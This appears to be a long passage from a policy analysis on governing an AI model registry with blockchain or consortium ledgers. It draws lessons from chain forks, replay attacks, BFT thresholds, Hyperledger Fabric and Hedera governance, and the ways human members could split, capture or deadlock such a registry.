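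Because a provider can end hosted access, a registry could reasonably let a hosted service open if nobody objected within 30 days, provided that a small group could still suspend it. Members would then not have to vote on thousands of minor variants.

Whether a modification has to wait should depend on what it changes. An operator who tightens a filter should be able to proceed at once, while one who gives the model new tools should have to wait as if for a new release. If no decision is made on a retrained model with a provisional authorisation, the model would be permitted for the first seven days and refused after that. The registry would also have to suspend the flawed version, because otherwise the operator could legally return to it after the seven days.

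Continued operation is the hardest case. If systems must stop whenever the registry issues no decision, anyone who can paralyse it can switch off services that hospitals and power companies depend on. But if systems may keep running, the operator of a dangerous model has a reason to paralyse the registry. Aarne and Petrie suggest a useful distinction between chips for research and development and chips that run finished systems. A lapse in permits could stop the research and development chips, since a lost week of training is expensive but seldom dangerous, while the other chips kept running under the fallback rules.

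Finished systems should still need renewal, perhaps once a year, on staggered dates. If a registry with 200 authorised services failed to act for a month, about 17 would lapse and the other 183 would keep running.

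## What happens when participants split over a rule change?

Participants who reject a registry's decision can keep their copies of the ledger and continue it under their own rules. The registry then has two branches that share all records up to the split but can differ after it. Public chains have split this way several times, and part of Bitcoin did so again in August 2026.

### Soft forks and hard forks

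A *node* is a computer that keeps a copy of a ledger and checks each new block against the rules. A *soft fork* makes those rules stricter. For example, a registry might start to require signatures from two evaluators on each authorisation instead of one. Nodes running the old software would still accept the new entries, because an entry with two signatures meets the old requirement. A *hard fork* allows something that the old software rejects, such as a new type of entry, so anyone who doesn't update stays on the old branch of the ledger.

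A soft fork can also split a ledger. On Bitcoin, operators called *miners* compete to add blocks, and nodes follow the valid branch with the most computing work behind it. If most miners enforce a stricter rule, their branch grows fastest and older nodes follow it. But if only a few miners enforce the rule, they reject nearly everyone else's blocks and end up on a separate branch.

Each branch starts with every entry made before the split. If Alice had ten coins, she now has ten on each branch and can spend them separately. She isn't necessarily richer, because buyers decide what each kind of coin is worth.

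### How can someone use a signature twice?

Suppose Alice pays Bob her ten coins on one branch. Bob can copy her signed message to the other branch, where the same key controls the same balance, and collect ten coins there too. In this *replay attack*, Alice's signature is genuine, but she meant it for only one branch.

The usual remedy is to include a branch identifier in every signed message, so that nodes on the other branch reject the message. Developers have to add the identifier to the software, preferably before the split. When Ethereum split in July 2016, people could replay transactions between the branches, and Ethereum Classic did not fix this until January 2017.

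Holders can protect themselves without an identifier, with some care. *Universal opt-in replay protection?* (2026), a discussion among Bitcoin developers, describes one way. The holder signs two different payments to their own accounts and sends one to each branch. Once each branch has confirmed a different payment, later payments from the coins on one branch are invalid on the other. If someone interferes, the holder loses only the fees. Combining old coins with some that a miner earned after the split also works, because the newer coins exist on only one branch.

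### Ethereum and The DAO, 2016

The DAO, one of the first DAOs, was an investment fund on Ethereum. It opened in April 2016 and collected about 11.5 million ETH, nearly 14% of all ETH then in existence. On 17 June an attacker exploited a flaw in its program to take 3.6 million ETH, worth around $50 million. The program held the money in a separate account for 28 days, which gave everyone else time to debate how to respond.

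Some people thought the attacker had merely used the program as written, and nobody should change the ledger to undo the result. Others, including the Ethereum Foundation, wanted to return the money. They proposed a hard fork that would move it to a contract from which investors could withdraw it, without changing other people's transactions.

The vote on the fork took place in mid-July, and holders had little notice of it. Holders of only 4.5 million of about 82 million ETH (5.5%) took part. Of the ETH voted, 87% was in favour, and one account supplied about a quarter of that. Holders of less than 5% of all ETH had therefore supported a change to everyone's ledger. The vote wasn't binding, so each miner, exchange and user still had to choose which software to run.

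The fork took effect on 20 July. Most of the community moved to the new branch, which kept the name Ethereum because the Foundation owned the trademark. A minority continued the old branch as Ethereum Classic, where the theft was not reversed. Exchanges soon listed its coin, so holders could sell their coins on whichever branch they disliked.

The volunteers who had moved some of The DAO's money out of the attacker's reach now also controlled 2.9 million coins on Ethereum Classic. In August they sent these coins to the exchange Poloniex to sell for ETH. They had converted 14% to ETH and other currencies when Poloniex froze the rest. It returned the frozen coins three weeks later.

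Ethereum Classic still exists, but smaller branches are easier to attack. In January 2019, attackers gained control of most of Ethereum Classic's mining power and spent the same coins, worth about $1.1 million, twice. Similar attacks in August 2020 cost exchanges an estimated $7 million.

### Bitcoin's block size, 2017

Bitcoin limited each block to one megabyte, which left room for only a few transactions per second. By 2017 many businesses and miners wanted bigger blocks. Their opponents feared that a larger ledger would be too expensive for ordinary people to store and check, leaving a few companies in control.

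On 1 August 2017 one group of supporters launched Bitcoin Cash, a hard fork with blocks of up to eight megabytes. Everyone who held bitcoin received the same number of Bitcoin Cash coins, and the new branch changed its signature format so that nobody could replay a transaction from one chain on the other. Customers who kept their bitcoin on an exchange had to wait for the exchange to hand over their Bitcoin Cash. Coinbase, a large American exchange, at first said it would not support Bitcoin Cash, and its customers could not use their coins until December.

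In May, a larger coalition of 58 companies with about 83% of Bitcoin's mining power agreed on a different plan, called SegWit2x. They would adopt SegWit, a soft fork that fits more transactions into a block, and then double the basic block size limit by a hard fork. SegWit took effect in August. The hard fork lost support as developers and many users objected, and futures traders priced the coin it would create far below ordinary bitcoin. The organisers called it off on 8 November, about a week before the planned date, because they had not built enough consensus.

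Mining power alone does not decide disputes over rule changes. SegWit2x had the support of most mining power but did not go ahead. Miners earn coins, which are worth mining only if somebody wants to buy them.

### Steem and Hive, 2020

Steem was a blockchain for social media. Twenty elected "witnesses" and one rotating witness added its blocks. Each coin holder could give their full voting weight to each of up to 30 candidates, so the group of voters with the most coins could fill all 20 elected seats.

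1. In February 2020 Justin Sun bought Steemit, the company that had launched Steem. It owned about a fifth of all the coins, which it had promised not to use for voting.
2. The elected witnesses feared that Sun would ignore the promise. They adopted a soft fork that froze the company's coins.
3. On 2 March the exchanges Binance, Huobi and Poloniex voted with coins that customers had deposited. With their help, Sun replaced all 20 witnesses and unfroze the company's coins.
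4. After protests, Binance and Huobi withdrew their votes. The community won back some seats, but neither side had enough to change the rules alone.
5. On 20 March Sun's opponents launched Hive, a hard fork that copied Steem's posts and most of its balances but left out the company's stake.

On Steem, exchanges voted with coins they held so that customers could trade them. The customers had not agreed to this. To vote, the exchanges also had to lock up the coins, which Steem normally took 13 weeks to release fully.

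Hive shows that the people who write a fork's software can leave out some balances. Its organisers also excluded accounts that they accused of helping Sun. Users who left for Hive could still lose what they held on the old branch. In May 2020 Steem's new witnesses adopted another hard fork, which took 23.6 million coins, then worth about $5 million, from 64 accounts, many of which belonged to Sun's opponents.

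### Bitcoin splits again, August 2026

The latest dispute concerned images and other data that people store in Bitcoin transactions. *Reduced Data Temporary Softfork* (Ohm, 2025), known as BIP 110, proposed limiting such data for one year. Supporters objected that miners collect a single fee for including the data, while everyone who runs a full node must handle it. Critics of the proposal warned of a split.

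Miners could signal support for BIP 110 by setting a marker in their blocks. The usual threshold for a soft fork of this kind is 95% of 2,016 consecutive blocks. Ohm lowered it to 55%, arguing that the change was urgent and temporary. If miners never reached 55%, nodes that enforced BIP 110 would reject every block without the marker from block 961,632 onwards, so every block on their branch from then on would signal support.

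Just under 2.5% of blocks carried the marker in the last full period before the deadline. The ledger split when block 961,632 arrived on 8 August. The Block's *Bitcoin’s BIP-110 supporters split onto minority chain as main network pulls ahead* (2026) reported that by 6 p.m. New York time that day, the minority chain had added two blocks and was seven behind. *BIP-110 monitoring stream* (2026) describes a live display that compared more than 50 nodes and let anyone watch the copies of the ledger diverge.

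The next day Atack (2026), in *BIP 110*, proposed marking the change as closed. Greg Tonoski objected that the change had taken effect, citing an estimated 18,000 nodes that enforced it. Another developer, Murch, replied that the main branch had added 134 blocks while the minority branch had added two, and that the minority branch's only miner had announced it was stopping. The node count is weaker evidence of support than it looks, because one person can run many nodes cheaply.

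The minority branch could not easily recover. Bitcoin adjusts mining difficulty only once every 2,016 blocks, which normally takes two weeks. Dashjr estimated in *Draft BIP* that the branch had about 0.15% of the previous mining power. At that rate, the next adjustment would take about 1,330 weeks (2/0.0015), or roughly 25 years.

Its supporters therefore made a hard fork to a different mining calculation, which existing Bitcoin machines can't perform. The first block under the new rules had to contain a newspaper headline dated 30 August, so the branch had presumably produced almost no blocks for three weeks.

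Each side says it has the real Bitcoin. Murch called the minority branch a "forkcoin", while Dashjr calls the majority branch "Spamcoin" and accuses its miners of attempting a hostile hard fork. Each branch is valid under its own rules, so neither side can prove its case by checking the ledger.

Some users had tried much the same tactic in 2017, when they threatened to reject blocks that did not signal support for SegWit. Miners gave in before the deadline. But most large companies already backed SegWit, whereas BIP 110 had very little support from miners, and the threat of leaving did not worry them much.

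### Who decides which branch counts?

Exchanges have a lot of influence because they decide which coin keeps the familiar name and whether customers can trade the other coin. Developers maintain the software and may own a trademark, as the Ethereum Foundation did. Users decide which coin they will accept as payment. SegWit2x had the support of most miners but failed because it did not win over enough exchanges, developers and users.

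Issuers of backed assets can sometimes settle a split alone. Suppose a company has issued a token that it will exchange for one dollar, and the ledger splits. There are now two tokens but still only one dollar in the bank, so the company has to choose which token to honor. When Ethereum replaced mining in 2022, some miners planned to continue the old branch. Circle and Tether, which issue the two largest dollar tokens, said they would support only the new one. Lending services and exchanges that depended on those tokens could hardly stay on the old branch.

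Most entries in an AI registry resemble a dollar token more than bitcoin, because they matter only if an enforcement point acts on them. After a split, the enforcement points would have to choose a branch, as Circle and Tether did. A majority of the registry's members might keep the ledger's name but have nobody else follow their branch.

### Is a fork a safeguard or a weakness?

Supporters of forking see it as protection against captured governance. Someone who buys most of the votes controls the ledger but can't force people to keep using it. The best evidence for this view is Steem, where Sun could fill the witnesses' seats, but many users and developers left for a ledger where the company had no coins. A buyer who expects users to leave has less reason to pay for control.

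The opposing view is that forks show how little a ledger's finality means. In 2016 a program's rules allowed a transfer, and the Ethereum community reversed it because enough people disliked the result. Defenders of Ethereum Classic worry that a community able to reverse a thief's transfer could also reverse those of an unpopular business.

Both views seem right, since participants who can abandon a captured ledger can also abandon an honest one. A determined majority can change a public chain's records fairly easily, though it is very hard for one person to do so. When nearly all the operators agree, as when the Cosmos Hub's validators moved a thief's coins in September 2026, they may not need to split. A registry that promised its members permanent, neutral records would be promising too much.

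### One model, two answers

Suppose the example registry covers data centres in two groups of countries, North and South. A Southern company offers a model called Heron through a hosted service. Northern testers report that Heron gives usable instructions for growing a dangerous virus, and the registry's members vote to revoke its authorisation. The Southern members think the test was unfair, so they reject the revocation and continue the ledger from the entry before it.

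The two branches share all records from before the split, including Heron's weight hash, the list of chips and the deposits. After the split, the Northern branch lists Heron as revoked and the Southern branch lists it as authorised.

The chips check weekly permits, not the ledger, and each permit needs signatures from five of the registry's nine signers. If five signers side with the North and four with the South, only the North can issue permits, and it could shut down the South's chips within a week by withholding them. If four support each side and the ninth refuses to sign for either, every chip stops. Both branches can issue permits only if at least one signer signs for both, because two separate groups of five would need ten people. In general, two groups with no shared signers can't both reach a threshold above half of the total.

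This protection disappears if a server issues the permits automatically. Each side might then have a copy of the server with the same key, and a chip would accept permits from either.

An operator could exploit this by replaying a permit. Suppose the North stops issuing permits to a Northern data centre that still runs Heron. The South's copy of the registry still lists the same chips as eligible, so the operator gets a permit there and sends it to the chips. The permit's signature, serial numbers and dates are correct. The seven-day expiry doesn't help much, because the operator can get another permit the next week.

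A branch identifier in each permit would stop this, but only if the chips were configured to accept a particular identifier. That setting would probably come from a signed software update. Whoever signs those updates would choose the branch for every chip that installed them, whatever the registry's members had voted for. The registry should settle who has that power before a dispute starts.

**Cloud providers.** Suppose a provider with data centres on both sides earns $20 million a year from Heron in the South, and a Northern regulator could fine it $500 million for hosting the model anywhere. If the provider thinks the chance of a fine is above 4%, it will drop Heron everywhere. A provider with no business in the North would keep the model, and Northern users could probably still reach it over the internet.

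If Northern law names a particular organisation as the registrar, a Northern court would follow that organisation's list, however many members had joined the other branch. A private contract is harder to interpret. If a hospital had agreed to buy only "models authorised by the registry", and nobody had considered a split, each side could argue that its branch was the registry. The contract should name the body whose decision counts and specify what happens if that body splits.

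A cautious enforcement point could treat Heron as refused whenever the branches disagree. That would be sensible for an irreversible step such as publishing weights. But it would also let any small faction block a competitor's model by copying the registry and revoking the model in its copy. Enforcement points would need an agreed list of the branches that count, or at least a minimum membership for a branch to count.

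A split could also come earlier than expected. BIP 110's data limits were due to start around 1 September, but the branches separated more than three weeks earlier, when nodes began to reject blocks without the marker. Crypto Finance's *BIP 110 and the Custody Implications of a Bitcoin Chain Split* warned other companies that hold customers' coins to prepare for the earlier date. A cloud provider should likewise watch for the day members start rejecting one another's entries, even if the disputed rule takes effect later.

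### What does a split do to limits and deposits?

Duplicating a limit when a registry splits can be more dangerous than duplicating a coin when a currency splits. Suppose the registry allows 100 very large training runs a year, and members have used 60 when it splits. Each branch inherits the remaining 40, so the two blocs can carry out a total of 140 runs that year without breaking either branch's rules. After a currency splits, the market can value the second coin at almost nothing, but no market cancels out the extra 40 runs, which use real chips and may produce real models.

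The members could prevent this by dividing the allowance in advance, as could two governments that keep separate logs. A bloc could still exceed its share, but it could not claim that the old rules allowed the extra runs.

Suppose a developer has deposited $100 million in dollar tokens, which it forfeits if it breaks the rules. After a split, both branches record the deposit, but the issuer will redeem the tokens on only one. On the other branch, the tokens are worthless, so the developer could break the rules without losing money. The issuer, which may know nothing about AI, would therefore decide which branch could still punish developers by taking their deposits.

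### What can a departing group take with it?

Hive's founders could take most of what they valued when they left Steem, because it consisted largely of software, posts and balances. Members who left an AI registry would find it harder to take what they valued.

| What the group wants | Can it copy this? | What it would need otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Entries and weight hashes | Yes, in minutes | |
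| Signing power over chips | Only the keys its own members hold | More signers, or new keys installed in the chips |
| Chips | No | Those already on its territory, or new ones |
| Legal authority | No | Governments that recognise its branch |
| Unpublished weights | No, unless a member has them | The developer's consent, or a theft |
| Published weights | Yes | |

The first and last rows are easy to confuse. A copy of the registry contains Heron's hash, which nobody can use to rebuild the model, whereas the published weights are the model itself, and people with a copy can use it without a registry.

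A group that objects to strict rules for an open model therefore has little reason to fork the registry, because it can download the weights. Forking matters more for closed models and compute, where the group depends on things it can't copy. If the South had plenty of its own chips and its governments recognised the new branch, it could leave easily. Without them, no data centre operator would follow its registry, even if the records were accurate.

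### Does leaving protect the people who leave?

Someone who disliked large blocks in 2017 could sell their Bitcoin Cash and lose nothing if it later failed. Leaving worked because the consequences of a bad decision stayed mostly on the branch where it was made.

The same is true of some AI decisions. If a registry charged unfair fees or blocked Southern developers to protect Northern ones, the Southern members could leave and be better off. If it allowed low-quality customer-service models, leaving would also let them keep those models out of their own markets.

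Rejecting a release decision doesn't protect members from a model that helps someone start an epidemic. Suppose Heron's release would cause $10 billion of damage, 40% of it in the North. The North can expect $4 billion of damage whether or not it recognises the authorisation. If it has five of the registry's 12 votes and leaves in protest, it also loses the chance to win over two more members before the next decision, and the remaining seven can authorise whatever they like.

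More branches also mean more chances for somebody to make a mistake. If each branch has an independent 10% chance of authorising a dangerous model, the chance that at least one of *m* branches does so is 1 − 0.9<sup>*m*</sup>, or 19% for two branches and 41% for five. If the weights are published, one branch's mistake makes them available to everyone. This calculation overstates the risk if the branches share evidence and make the same decisions, but groups that split over evidence are unlikely to do that.

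This changes how members bargain before a split. A bloc that wants to release a model can gain by leaving, so the others will take its threat to leave seriously and may loosen the rules to keep it. A bloc that wants to prevent a release has less leverage, because everyone knows it would gain very little by leaving. The possibility of a fork would therefore tend to weaken an AI registry's rules, even if no fork ever happened.

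A strict bloc could still have leverage if it controlled something the others needed. If the North made most of the world's advanced chips, it could refuse to sell them to any country that hosted Heron. That might well persuade the South to accept the revocation, but the North could make the same threat without a ledger.

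## Does a permissioned consortium avoid these failures?

In a permissioned consortium, members vote as named organisations and have no tokens to sell, so nobody can buy a majority on an exchange. But the members are few, know one another and have to obey their own governments. They can collude more easily than strangers, and a handful of them can halt the ledger.

### How do known members keep a ledger?

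A consortium knows who its members are, so it can give each of them one vote without tokens. As *Decentralizing Trust* (2025) points out, the organisations that share control may have different incentives, so the method has to work even if some of them cheat.

Typically, one member proposes the next entry, the others check it, and the entry becomes final once enough of them have signed. Suppose there are *n* members, *q* of whom must sign, and up to *f* are *Byzantine*, which means that they may do anything, including sign two contradictory entries. The ledger needs two things:

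1. The honest members must be able to finish without the others, who may stay silent. So *q* ≤ *n* − *f*.
2. Any two groups of *q* must have at least one honest member in common, who will refuse to sign contradictory entries. So 2*q* − *n* ≥ *f* + 1.

Putting the largest permitted *q* into the second condition gives *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1.

With ten members, *f* is 3 and *q* is 7. Any two groups of seven share at least four members, and at most three of those are dishonest. If four members stay silent, the other six can't add anything to the ledger. They can't remove the silent members either, because a membership change is also a ledger entry and needs seven signatures.

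Four members can do more harm by signing two conflicting entries. They show three honest members an entry that authorises the Heron model and the other three an entry that refuses it. Each entry collects 3 + 4 = 7 signatures, so a cloud provider could see a valid authorisation while a regulator sees a valid refusal.

However, the four would leave evidence. *BFT Protocol Forensics* (2020) analyses this same split into two honest groups and one dishonest one. It shows that, for a standard protocol, the honest members' records can prove which four cheated, as long as not too many others did. But the proof comes only after the cheating, so it would help little if the developer had already published Heron's weights.

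The example registry's consortium has 12 members but tolerates only three dishonest ones, the same as a consortium of ten. It would need 13 members to tolerate four.

### What if members can only crash?

Some ledgers are designed to handle members that crash but not members that lie. LF Decentralized Trust's *Hyperledger Fabric v3* calls these systems *crash fault tolerant*. They need only a simple majority of members online, so a group of nine can continue with four offline. A Byzantine fault tolerant system, which also handles members that lie, can tolerate only two faulty members out of nine.

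These protocols are vulnerable to dishonest members. In Raft, a common example, an elected leader orders the entries, and the other members rely on the leader to tell them what a majority has accepted. A dishonest leader could tell some members that the group had authorised a model and tell the rest that it had refused. *CFT-Forensics* (2023) notes that even one Byzantine member can produce contradictory records in these systems. It proposes changes that would let an auditor identify at least one culprit afterwards, with proof, but would not prevent the contradiction.

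If each of ten members independently has a 5% chance of falling under an attacker's control, the chance that at least one does is 40%, and the chance that at least four do is about 0.1%. The choice of protocol therefore matters a great deal, although the chance of losing four or more would be much higher if the members shared a signing tool or cloud provider.

Hyperledger Fabric, a popular open-source program for running consortium ledgers, relied on Raft for years. According to Fabric's release notes, version 3.0 was the first to withstand malicious behaviour by the organisations that put entries in order, as long as fewer than a third of them are dishonest. LF Decentralized Trust announced this as an option, so a consortium that runs Fabric may still be using Raft, which lacks this protection. An AI registry should not use Raft, because its members would include rivals with much to gain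 from a false entry.

### How does a consortium change its rules?

Fabric calls a smart contract *chaincode*. Under the process in Hyperledger Fabric's *Fabric chaincode lifecycle*, the 12 members of the example registry would replace their voting program as follows:

1. One or more organisations put the new program into a package.
2. Each organisation that will run it installs the package on its own computers. The software returns an identifier that includes a hash of the package.
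3. An administrator at each organisation approves a *definition*, which lists the program's name, version number and *endorsement policy*. The endorsement policy sets which organisations must run the program and sign its results before they count. Each approval acts as that organisation's vote.
4. Once enough organisations have approved, any one of them can commit the definition to the ledger. The default is a majority, or seven of the 12. The new program then starts, usually within minutes.

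An organisation that refuses to approve a program's definition can't run the program or sign its results, but its copy of the ledger still receives the entries that the others make. If no definition gets enough approvals, nobody can use the new program. If the program is an upgrade, the old version should stay in place.

The process has no timelock. Someone who gained administrator access at seven organisations could replace the registry's program before the other five noticed, so the members would have to add a delay themselves.

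Members that approve the same definition don't necessarily run the same code, because Fabric lets each organisation install its own version, perhaps with extra checks. An evaluator could install a version that signs an authorisation only if the evaluator's own test report is attached. But a member could also approve a definition without installing the program, and so vote for rules it had never examined. Members who want identical code can compare the hashes in their package identifiers.

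The rule for changing a program is separate from the rule for using it. A majority of members may have to approve the program, but its endorsement policy could require only one organisation's signature. A single member could then issue release authorisations alone under a program that seven members had approved.

Other policies govern membership and configuration. Hyperledger Fabric's *Channel policies* describes an administrators' policy that a majority of the organisations can satisfy through their own administrators. Fabric also allows more specific rules, such as requiring one administrator from a named organisation plus any two others, which would give the named organisation a veto.

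### Where can a founder dominate?

The organisation that sets up a Fabric ledger can choose settings that leave it in charge. For instance, it can replace the majority rule for program changes with a list of approved organisations that contains only itself. If it also runs all the computers that put entries in order, it can delay a rival's entries or stop the ledger, however many members have a vote.

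The other weak point is identity. *On the Security and Privacy of Hyperledger Fabric* (2021) explains that only parties with the right credentials can read from or write to a Fabric ledger. A certificate authority issues those credentials, and each organisation can run its own. But running one takes work, and small members might well let the founder or a cloud company do it for them. If one company issued credentials for seven of the 12 members, it could create an administrator for each of the seven and approve whatever it liked, and the ledger would show seven organisations in agreement.

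A founder may also own something the other members need. The Hedera network initially depended on patents owned by its founders' company, Swirlds. In 2022, the network's governing council bought the patents with about $76 million worth of hbars, the network's currency. Hedera Council describes this as an arm's-length deal. But Swirlds had appointed the first 25 members, and elections began only that April, so it had probably chosen most of the organisations that voted on the purchase. This was a conflict of interest, but it doesn't show that the price was unfair.

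### How have real consortia fared?

**Diem** had a strong list of members but never launched. Facebook and its partners announced it in 2019 as Libra, a payment network that a group of companies would run together. According to Banking Dive, its backers, which included Uber, Spotify and Coinbase, committed $10 million each. The project first sought approval in Switzerland. Central Banking's *Diem confirms sale of stablecoin technology* reports that the project then moved to the United States in 2021 to concentrate on a dollar-backed currency.

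US politicians were hostile from early on. Congress summoned Mark Zuckerberg to testify, and The Block's *Diem Association confirms sale of crypto payment network to Silvergate* reports that five Democratic senators called for the project to shut down. Diem sold its assets in January 2022. In *Statement by Diem CEO Stuart Levey on the Sale* (Diem Association, 2022), Levey wrote that a senior regulator had called Diem the best-designed project of its kind the government had seen, but that talks with federal regulators made clear it "could not move ahead".

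Levey had an obvious reason to praise the technology and blame the regulators, but nothing suggests that the ledger itself failed. The public never used it, so nobody can tell how it would have performed. Regulators could stop Diem because it had an address, a chief executive and members with other businesses to protect. An AI registry would be just as easy to stop. Regulators might stop one that laboratories set up without government support, although they would have less reason to fear a list of models than a new currency.

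TradeLens worked, but not enough companies used it. IBM and the shipping company Maersk launched it in 2018 to replace the paper documents that accompany freight. One obvious difficulty was that Maersk's competitors would be using a platform built by a rival. Two of the largest, including MSC with its 560 ships, did join, as IBM's *CMA CGM and MSC Complete TradeLens Integration and Join as Foundation Carriers* (2020) announced.

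Two years later, Maersk said the platform was viable but that "full global industry collaboration has not been achieved", according to Reuters' *Maersk, IBM discontinue shipping blockchain platform* (2022). FreightWaves' *TradeLens global data-sharing platform shuttering* adds that the platform had not become commercially viable. PierNext's *The closure of TradeLens*, from the Port of Barcelona, says the technology had shown it could solve several cargo-tracking problems. Rivalry may have kept some companies away, but it can't be the whole explanation, because major rivals took part.

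Public funding could solve the money problem for an AI registry, but incomplete membership is more serious. A shipping platform that covers most of the world's freight is still useful to its customers, whereas a registry that lacks one frontier developer may lack the model people are worried about. A law could require developers to join, but then the registry's coverage would depend mostly on the law rather than on the consortium.

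TradeLens also shows how much control founders can keep. Its two founding companies decided to close it, and the other participants had about four months to make other arrangements.

### Hedera's council

Hedera has lasted longer. Anyone can use its ledger, but only council members maintain it and vote on its rules. Owning hbars does not give anyone a vote on the council. The council was still growing in November 2026, when it announced that Apex Group, a financial services company, had joined (Hedera Council, 2026).

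Hedera Council's *Fifth Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Hedera Hashgraph, LLC* (2025) limits the council to 39 members with one vote each. Members serve three-year terms and can serve no more than two in a row. They can't sell their seats, and can transfer them only to an affiliated company, with consent. An attacker could still buy a member company, but the board can treat a change of owner as grounds for removing the member. Failure to report the change within a week of its becoming public is automatically grounds for removal.

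Swirlds has one vote, like every other council member, but its seat is permanent. The removal procedures cover only the others. Two-thirds of the council could presumably amend the agreement to change this.

In March 2023 an attacker used a flaw in the network's core software to steal about $600,000 from several exchanges on Hedera. Blanchard and Popowycz (2023), in *Analysis & Remediation of the Precompile Attack on the Hedera Network*, describe the response:

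1. The exchanges reported the theft.
2. Eleven hours later, operations staff disabled the *proxies*, the computers through which users reach the network. This stopped the attacker along with everyone else.
3. Developers wrote and tested a fix.
4. Council members signed the software update, which took effect 41 hours after the discovery.

Hedera's security chief, Popowycz, and founder Leemon Baird decided with staff of a Swirlds subsidiary to cut off access. The council's technical committee had approved the proxies in 2020 as a precaution and planned to hand them over to members eventually. By 2023, 14 members had installed their own, but the operations staff could still access all of them.

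The staff probably made the right choice, since a council that meets quarterly could hardly have acted so fast. But their action shows that a few employees could shut users out of a network that 39 organisations were supposed to govern equally. If an AI registry's secretariat had similar access to the server that issues weekly compute permits, it could idle the world's registered chips without a vote by the members. The members should decide in advance how long such a shutdown can last without their approval.

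### Can a faction capture the membership?

A consortium's majority can choose who else gets to vote. Hedera's council admits new members by majority vote and can expel existing ones by a two-thirds vote. Suppose the example registry copied these thresholds and seven of its 12 members formed a faction. They would be one vote short of the eight needed to expel an opponent. If they admitted three allies, they would have ten of 15 votes, exactly two-thirds, and could expel the other five members one by one. Hedera's limit of 39 seats makes this harder when the council is nearly full, so a registry should set a limit too.

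A minority could also force a member out. Renewing a member's first term takes two-thirds of the council, so in a registry with 12 members, five could block the renewal of an evaluator who had been too critical. If the board finds that a member has broken the rules, that member stays only if two-thirds of the council vote to keep it. Absences count against the accused, because Hedera calculates every threshold from the council's full membership. Two of the board's five directors could make the finding at a meeting of three.

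Counting absences this way means apathy tends to block decisions, including routine software fixes, whereas a low quorum in a DAO lets a few voters pass proposals. If ten of 39 members don't vote, a proposal needs 20 of the remaining 29, or 69%.

### Would frontier laboratories govern one another well?

Laboratories understand the evidence better than almost anyone, and could show one another test results they would never publish. They also share an interest in getting models released, and would repeatedly vote on one another's releases.

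Suppose Laboratory A thinks Laboratory B's new model has a 2% chance of causing an accident that would cost A $1 billion in lost sales and stricter laws. That is an expected loss of $20 million. But A's own model comes up for approval next quarter. If A votes no, B may retaliate, and A puts the expected cost of that at $45 million. So A votes yes, even though it thinks the release is a mistake. The bargain involves no payment, and it doesn't need a Dark DAO to enforce it because each laboratory can see how the others voted.

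Hedera's ethics policy provides for members to sit out votes in which they have a conflict of interest, but A would still fear B's next vote. The laboratories could also use the registry to keep newcomers out by setting membership criteria that only large companies could meet.

### Would national regulators do better?

A consortium of regulators could enforce its decisions, because its members can fine a company or order a cloud provider to stop hosting a model. Regulators also don't sell AI, though a government that backs a leading domestic AI company may act much as if it did.

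Their main difficulty is alliances. In a ledger with ten national regulators, an alliance of four can halt everything and has just enough votes to produce conflicting records. The members should therefore base the size of the group on the largest alliance they can imagine acting together. If that alliance has four seats, they need 13 members. If every EU country had its own seat and the 27 might act as one, they would need 82, so giving the EU a single seat would be more sensible.

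A deadlock would also stop new compute permits if each one needed an entry on the ledger. An alliance that had its own unlocked chips could use the deadlock to extract concessions, like a state that withholds its signature from a flexHEG update. The other six regulators would need a hard fork to continue without the four.

The consortium's legal home also affects who can keep a seat. Hedera's council is a Delaware company, and it can remove a member that the US Treasury places on its main sanctions list. If an AI registry had the same clause, the United States could put a Chinese laboratory's seat, or even a Chinese regulator's, at risk by sanctioning it. A treaty organisation might avoid this but would take far longer to set up.

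Membership also would not bind a government that had already decided to act. The United States acted alone against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, and probably would have done so whatever a consortium had decided.

### What would independent evaluators add?

Evaluators know how to test a model and don't earn money from its release. They may still depend on developers for access and fees, and an evaluator who votes against a release might not get the next contract. The registry could charge all developers a fee and choose the evaluators for each model at random, so that no developer could reward an evaluator for a favorable vote.

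A mixed consortium works best if its members have different powers. Suppose the registry has four laboratories, four regulators and four evaluators. All of them could keep copies of the ledger and sign its entries, so the laboratories can check that nobody has tampered with their records. Only the regulators and evaluators would vote on releases, and a release would need three of the four votes in each group. Fabric's policies can express this rule.

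A developer would then need the votes of three regulators and three evaluators to get a bad release approved, so winning over all four regulators would not be enough. However, any two regulators, or any two evaluators, could block a good release. Changes to the registry's program could require three votes from each group, including the laboratories. The laboratories couldn't then weaken the rules alone, but they could stop the other groups from making them unworkable.

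The 12 record keepers would still need a thirteenth, perhaps a university. Otherwise the four laboratories could together sign two conflicting versions of the ledger, even if they had no vote on releases.

### Who can hold the members to account?

The best argument for a consortium is that its members can be held legally accountable. Bribing an official is a crime in most countries, and an investigator can subpoena a company's emails. Members also act under their own names, so a laboratory that double-signed an entry would have to explain why.

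But a consortium's internal rules may protect members more than outsiders. Under Hedera's agreement, members who act in good faith within their authority owe the council no fiduciary duty (a duty to put its interests first). Directors owe this duty, but only the council and its current members can sue them for breaking it. Disputes over the agreement go to private arbitration in New York. These are ordinary business terms, and outsiders can still use the general law. If an AI registry adopted them, though, someone harmed by a wrongly authorised model would have no claim under the registry's own rules, and a regulator might have to create one by statute.

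Outsiders may not find out what the members decided. Hedera publishes the minutes of its meetings within 30 days of members accepting them, which is better than many companies do. But the notice of a meeting doesn't have to state the meeting's purpose, so the public may learn of a vote only after it has happened. Start-ups, makers of open models and countries without a seat would want to comment before a release decision, and people affected by it might too.

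Secrecy also makes it easier to alter past records. On a public chain, thousands of strangers have old copies and would notice a change. In a closed ledger with ten members, seven could sign a new version of an old entry and present it to a court as the original. The other three would have copies of the real entry, with signatures to prove it, but they might hesitate to produce them, especially if they had signed a confidentiality clause or wanted the seven's votes. If all ten agreed to the change, no outsider would have an old copy to compare with the new one.

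The registry could remedy this with little effort by regularly publishing a signed fingerprint of its whole ledger, as a transparency log does, and letting outside witnesses keep it. Confidential reports would stay private.

### Public chain or consortium?

The table compares a public chain that uses token voting with a consortium that gives each member one vote and uses a Byzantine protocol.

| Failure | Public chain | Consortium | Which does better? |
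|---|---|---|---|
| Bought, borrowed or rented votes | Strangers can get votes whenever tokens are for sale | Members have no tokens to sell, but can take bribes or change owners | Consortium |
| Low turnout | A small group can pass a proposal | Absences block decisions if thresholds count every member | Consortium for releases; less clear for routine fixes |
| Collusion | Large holders can combine, often under hidden identities | Members can easily trade favours, but investigators know who they are | Neither |
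| Stolen or misused keys | One upgrade key may be enough | An attacker needs several organisations, unless they share a tool or certificate authority | Consortium, if members are truly separate |
| Misused emergency powers | A security council or a group of validators may act without a vote | Operations staff may do the same | Neither |
| Deadlock | A failed vote usually leaves the old rules running | Just over a third of the members can stop the ledger | Public chain |
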